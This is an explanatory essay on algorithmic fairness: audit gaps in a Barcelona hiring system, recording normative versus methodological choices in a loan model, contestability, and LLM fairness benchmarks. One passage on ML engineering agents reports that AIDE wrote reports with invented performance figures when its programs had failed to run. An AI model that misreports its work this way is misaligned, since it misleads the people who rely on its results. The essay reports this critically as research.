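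Galdón-Clavell, who works at the audit firm Eticas, overstates the case a little in arguing that this system would have passed an audit of the kind New York City requires. In 2017, about 18% of candidates reached a shortlist and the gender gap in shortlisting was 6.5 percentage points, so the ratio between men's and women's shortlisting rates was near 0.7. An auditor looking at shortlists that year would have seen the problem without splitting the figures by salary or age. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points, with no recorded change to the software. The stage and year an auditor picks can therefore matter as much as the metric.

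The audit can't show what caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, a quarter of the records gave no gender, and the agency does not systematically record what happens after shortlisting. This lack of follow-up data also makes the reassuring hiring figures less certain. Men's shortlisting rate was below 10% in every salary band but 11.9% overall, so many of the shortlisted candidates must have been considered for jobs with no recorded salary.

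Its most useful findings concern missing information. TalentClue's maker would not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform ranks people. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. An analyst might have excluded older people because the employer asked for it, because a filter was left over from an earlier search, or because the analyst privately believed they wouldn't fit in. The records would be the same in each case. Narayanan's argument that fairness belongs to the whole organisation is persuasive here, since no test of TalentClue alone could have found these gaps. But even an audit of the whole organisation can't distinguish a value judgement from a technical mistake if nobody recorded the choice.

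## How a modelling team can sort, record and hand over its choices

A modelling team can avoid gaps like those in Barcelona Activa's records by writing down each choice that affects people, who made it and why, and whether it is normative or methodological. The team can then hand the normative choices to someone with the authority to make them.

As a rough test, a choice has a normative part if two people who agree about all the facts, including what the data can and can't support, could still disagree about it. It has a methodological part if two people who want the same things could still disagree about it. Many choices have both parts, which the team has to separate.

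### A workflow with three questions

Bothmann and colleagues describe such a process in the appendix to *What Is Fairness?* Before any modelling, someone answers the three normative questions. If there are protected attributes, experts then approximate the FiND world. Finally, they train a model to make predictions.

The measure of task-specific equality, *w*, can combine something the institution observes, *v*, with something it has to estimate, *z*:

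$$w = f(v, z)$$

For a loan, *v* might be the amount requested and *z* the probability of default. The choice of *f* is normative, and so is the cut-off, which might be stricter for larger loans. The experts estimate only *z*. For income tax there may be no *z*, in which case there is nothing to model.

Bothmann and colleagues also require the decision rule *s* to be monotonic, so that a person's treatment moves in only one direction as *w* rises. A team can check this before launch. This requirement would rule out the upper thresholds that Wilms and Heitz found on some frontiers.

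The workflow is less clear about who should answer the questions. The appendix describes the choice of protected attributes as a matter for broad social discussion, but assigns it to subject-matter researchers, who also draw the causal graph. A credit analyst may know which arrows belong in the graph but has no special authority over which attributes deserve protection. Bothmann and colleagues also remark in passing that measuring a model's error by squared distance, a common method, is "another normative choice". That choice falls in the experts' half of the workflow.

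### Splitting the choice of target

The target variable is the most important choice to split. Suppose the lender records a borrower as a defaulter once they are three months behind. After the telephone calls about the 75 incomplete files, the records for borrowers like group B's low scorers show 225 repayments and 525 defaults, so the estimated repayment probability is 0.30. Suppose also that 60 of the 525 later caught up and repaid in full. Counting them as repayers raises the estimate to 0.38.

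The team can split the choice in four steps:

1. The lender's board describes what it cares about without mentioning any data, for example that borrowers repay in full, or that they repay on time.
2. The team finds out which records capture this, and how accurately.
3. The team works out how much the possible definitions change the estimates and the decisions.
4. If the definitions lead to different decisions, the board chooses between them with those figures in front of it.

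The lender can treat what a late payment costs it as a factual question, but how much a lapse should count against someone who recovered from it is a normative one. If the board gives a repaid loan in B a weight of 2, B's threshold is 0.33, and its low scorers get loans under only one of the two definitions. With a weight of 3, the threshold is 0.25 and they get loans under both, so the board can leave the definition as it is.

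The CarCorp team skipped the fourth step when it switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores.

### A record for the loan example

The record below assumes that the law allows separate thresholds for A and B, and that the board has chosen a weight of 3.

| Choice | Type | Who decided | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score applicants | Normative | Board, after meeting borrowers | Loan officers treated similar people differently | Scores predict no better than officers did |
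| Group membership may not count against anyone | Normative | Legislature | Equality before the law | New legislation |
| Three months behind counts as default | Normative | Board | The bank must set money aside at that point | More than a fifth of these borrowers later repay in full |
| Telephone borrowers with incomplete files | Methodological | Modelling team | 75 files ended before the last payment | Answers that don't match bank statements |
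| Use a simple points system | Methodological | Modelling team | As accurate as the alternatives and easier to check | An equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups |
| A repaid loan in B counts as 3 | Normative | Board | Few other lenders serve B | Other lenders arrive, or a default costs 1.3 instead of 1 |
| Thresholds of 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B | Arithmetic | Modelling team | Follows from the weight and the cost of a default | A change in either |
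| Offer payment holidays to borrowers in trouble | Normative | Board | The formula ignores what a default does to the borrower | Borrowers who default still lose their homes |

Before the board signs, the team should also give it a forecast. With these choices, the bank lends to all 1,000 applicants in B and to 750 in A. It can expect 225 of B's 750 low scorers to repay and 525 to default, which would cut its profit from 600 to 300.

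The record includes payment holidays because of an argument in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021). The paper calls for "value legibility", which means that designers must either model an effect known to matter morally or deal with it some other way. The lender's formula omits a borrower's hardship after a default, so that hardship would be easy to forget without its own line in the record.

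### Stating assumptions, then changing them

Machine learning researchers are used to stating awkward mathematical assumptions. For example, the guarantee for Hogwild!, a method for training a model on several processors at once, rests on the stated assumption that each update changes only a few of the model's parameters. Readers can therefore tell when the guarantee doesn't apply to their problem. Cooper proposes that researchers state their normative assumptions just as openly.

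Cooper's example is a proposal by Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues to collect more features only about a disadvantaged group. The available data are less informative about its members, so extra features would make predictions about them more accurate without affecting anyone else. The mathematics is sound, but the researchers assume that collecting data does no harm. Cooper points out that many such groups already face more surveillance than other Americans. If the researchers had written the assumption down, they could have asked how much surveillance people would accept for a given gain in fairness, and whether a few good features would be enough.

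The same objection applies to the lender's telephone calls, which looked purely methodological. If the lender calls only people in B about their old debts, that group bears all of the intrusion. Also calling people in A whose files are incomplete would spread the burden across both groups and improve the estimates for A.

Cooper also suggests changing the normative assumptions to see whether the conclusion survives, as researchers already do with mathematical ones. B's low scorers get loans at any weight above 2.33. Board members who want 3 and those who want 5 therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, but someone who wants 2 is proposing a different policy. Before the telephone calls, when the estimate was 0.2, weights of 3 and 5 led to opposite decisions. By testing a range of weights, the team can show the board which of its disagreements affect who gets a loan.

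Fish and Stark write that modellers "always take part in the contest" over values, which implies that the team is never neutral, even when recording other people's choices. They also expect goal-setting to run alongside model-building. On that view, the board's entries should be provisional, and the team should show other people which options it left out before the board met.

### Who should answer a complaint

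A record helps an institution send a complaint to the right person. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes an institution's ethical norms from its factual beliefs. A lender's norms include its principle of lending to people who will repay and the threshold at which it accepts the risk of being wrong. Its beliefs include the model's estimate and the details the lender has recorded about an applicant.

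Suppose the bank refuses a woman in group A who scored 0.2. If her income is recorded wrongly, a clerk can correct the file and rerun the model. If she thinks a repaid loan in A should count for as much as one in B, only the board can answer her, and figures on the model's accuracy would not address her objection. The AMS in Austria made the mistake of citing such figures when critics objected to its priorities.

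Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on challenges to the facts. (Their terms can mislead. They call a decision "normatively contestable" when it is wrong by the institution's *own* principle, such as a refusal to someone who would have repaid. An objection to the principle itself is a separate matter.) They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- the institution had incorrect information about the person, and the correct information would change the result;
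- the person has relevant information that the model didn't use, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts of the essay;
- equally good models disagree about the person.

If 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would reject her, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is right. That is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to approve her, since most of the models would reject her.

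The usual explanations of a model's output help people less. An explanation might show an applicant who was refused a loan that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a *larger* one, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, this conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, so the refusal could still be right.

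They therefore propose letting people see the data held about them, try the model with other inputs, submit new evidence and learn how far equally good models disagree. They acknowledge that this would cost institutions money and might expose trade secrets. But European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, and they argue that this right means little without such information. Their account works best when the lender wants to find its own mistakes, and they leave open what to do when the two sides are adversaries.

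### When software agents build the model

Machine learning engineering agents are AI systems that take raw data and an instruction in ordinary language, then prepare the data, choose a model and write the code. The user may never see most of the agent's choices. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter tested two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on detecting skin cancer from photographs (*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, 2026).

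Each agent ran seven times on each of four instructions. The first and simplest was a dermatologist's request for a model that separates malignant from benign lesions. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third asked for the smallest possible gap in AUC between light and dark skin without making the model worse overall. The fourth and most detailed also suggested techniques, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

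With the two vaguer instructions, AIDE's programs never used the column that recorded skin tone. When the instruction specified the gap, three of AIDE's seven programs measured it properly and tried to reduce it. All seven did so when the instruction also suggested techniques. When told to "be fair", MLZero rebalanced the malignant and benign cases, which has nothing to do with skin tone. Even with the most detailed instruction, only two of MLZero's seven programs weighted the skin-tone groups.

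None of this made the results fairer. Every program's AUC was at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists', and the programs that reweighted the groups often did little better than guessing for the darkest skin. The agents failed in two ways that need different remedies. The instruction to "be fair" left the normative question open, and neither agent worked out a sensible answer. When the instruction included an answer, AIDE mostly followed it, but its methods weren't good enough to produce the intended result.

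Richter and colleagues also found that a software bug had stopped some of AIDE's programs from running, and that AIDE had still written reports with invented performance figures. A team that lets an agent fill in its decision record should therefore recompute the figures. The agents used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the study is poor evidence about what today's agents can build. A better agent would still need someone to choose which gap to close and what to give up for it.

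### Questions of fact and value put to language models

People can ask a language model a question of fact and a question of value in nearly the same words. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each that separate the two. Four contain descriptive questions, such as which racial group is overrepresented in an occupation, and four contain normative questions, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit one group into an occupation. They left out a third common type of test, in which a researcher compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", because the prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should describe the world or improve on it.

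In each benchmark, a model should distinguish between groups in half the questions and treat them alike in the other half. The difference awareness score is the share of the first half that the model gets right. A second score, contextual awareness, falls when the model distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored almost perfectly on older fairness benchmarks, most of which reward a model for ignoring group differences. They rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. This instruction was about values, but it could change factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

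Scores on the normative half should be read in light of the values each benchmark assumes. In one benchmark, the correct answers favour a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark those answers wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this, and want designers of such tests to state their values openly so that people can contest them. They also advise against averaging the eight scores.

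Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had models answer normative questions in two steps, first deciding whether group differences should count in the case and then answering the question. This produced the best difference awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The first step is itself a value judgement, so the method doesn't separate values from facts, but it makes the judgement explicit, so a user could replace it. However, correcting the first answer did not always improve the second, so a team that supplies a value judgement still has to check that the model's answers reflect it.

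*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for teams that use language models to compare applicants. The researchers described 697 pairs of equally qualified people from different social groups and asked six models who was *likely* to do better and who *should*. Each model's score was the share of cases in which it treated the two people equally when deciding, minus the share in which it did so when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55, so it often predicted discrimination that it would not recommend. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it usually gave equal answers to both questions, and did so slightly more often when predicting.

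When the instructions required a choice between the two people, all six models tended to favour whoever came first in the prompt. The order of the names could therefore affect who got the job, though few teams would think to list it among their choices. A team that uses a language model to choose between candidates should record the exact prompt and run each pair in both orders.

### What the record costs

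Keeping a record takes time, and no board could consider every combination of modelling choices. A team could use multiverse analysis to find the choices that change how people are treated, then write full entries only for those.

A record can also make a judgement look more exact than it is. The board's weight of 3 means only "more than 2.33", and the team should write it that way. Benchmark scores have the same problem. Bhargava and colleagues found that removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt could shift a model's average score by up to 0.46, enough to change the ranking. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports a wider range for Llama 3.2, a small model whose contextual awareness score on one of the normative benchmarks ran from 0.017 to 0.891 across 22 versions of the prompt. A team that reports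 such a score should also report how much it varies between prompts.

The most serious danger is that a team labels a choice "normative" and leaves it to the board, the board never discusses it, and the software's default setting goes live. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people in the Netherlands who work on machine learning and public health, and found signs of this. 58% reported that their projects defined fairness minimally or not at all at the design stage, and 81% reported little or no monitoring afterwards. Only 14% used fairness metrics, while 52% discussed bias informally. When they reported bias, 72% suggested further research or proposed improvements, and 11% corrected the problem immediately.

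The respondents seem to have cared about fairness, since most would have accepted a small or moderate loss of accuracy for it. But half said their organisation had no training on the subject, and none named internal training as a source of their knowledge. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages describe only these respondents. Better software would solve only part of the problem. In 2022, Wesley Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try out fairness toolkits, which calculate metrics and apply corrections, and concluded that the tools should do more to help people fit the metrics to their setting and discuss them with colleagues.

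A team can make it harder for a board to avoid deciding by giving every normative entry a named person and a deadline, and by agreeing in advance not to launch the system while any entry is blank. The board may still decide badly. Bothmann and colleagues warn that no technique can repair the result if the people who answer the normative questions choose discriminatory norms.
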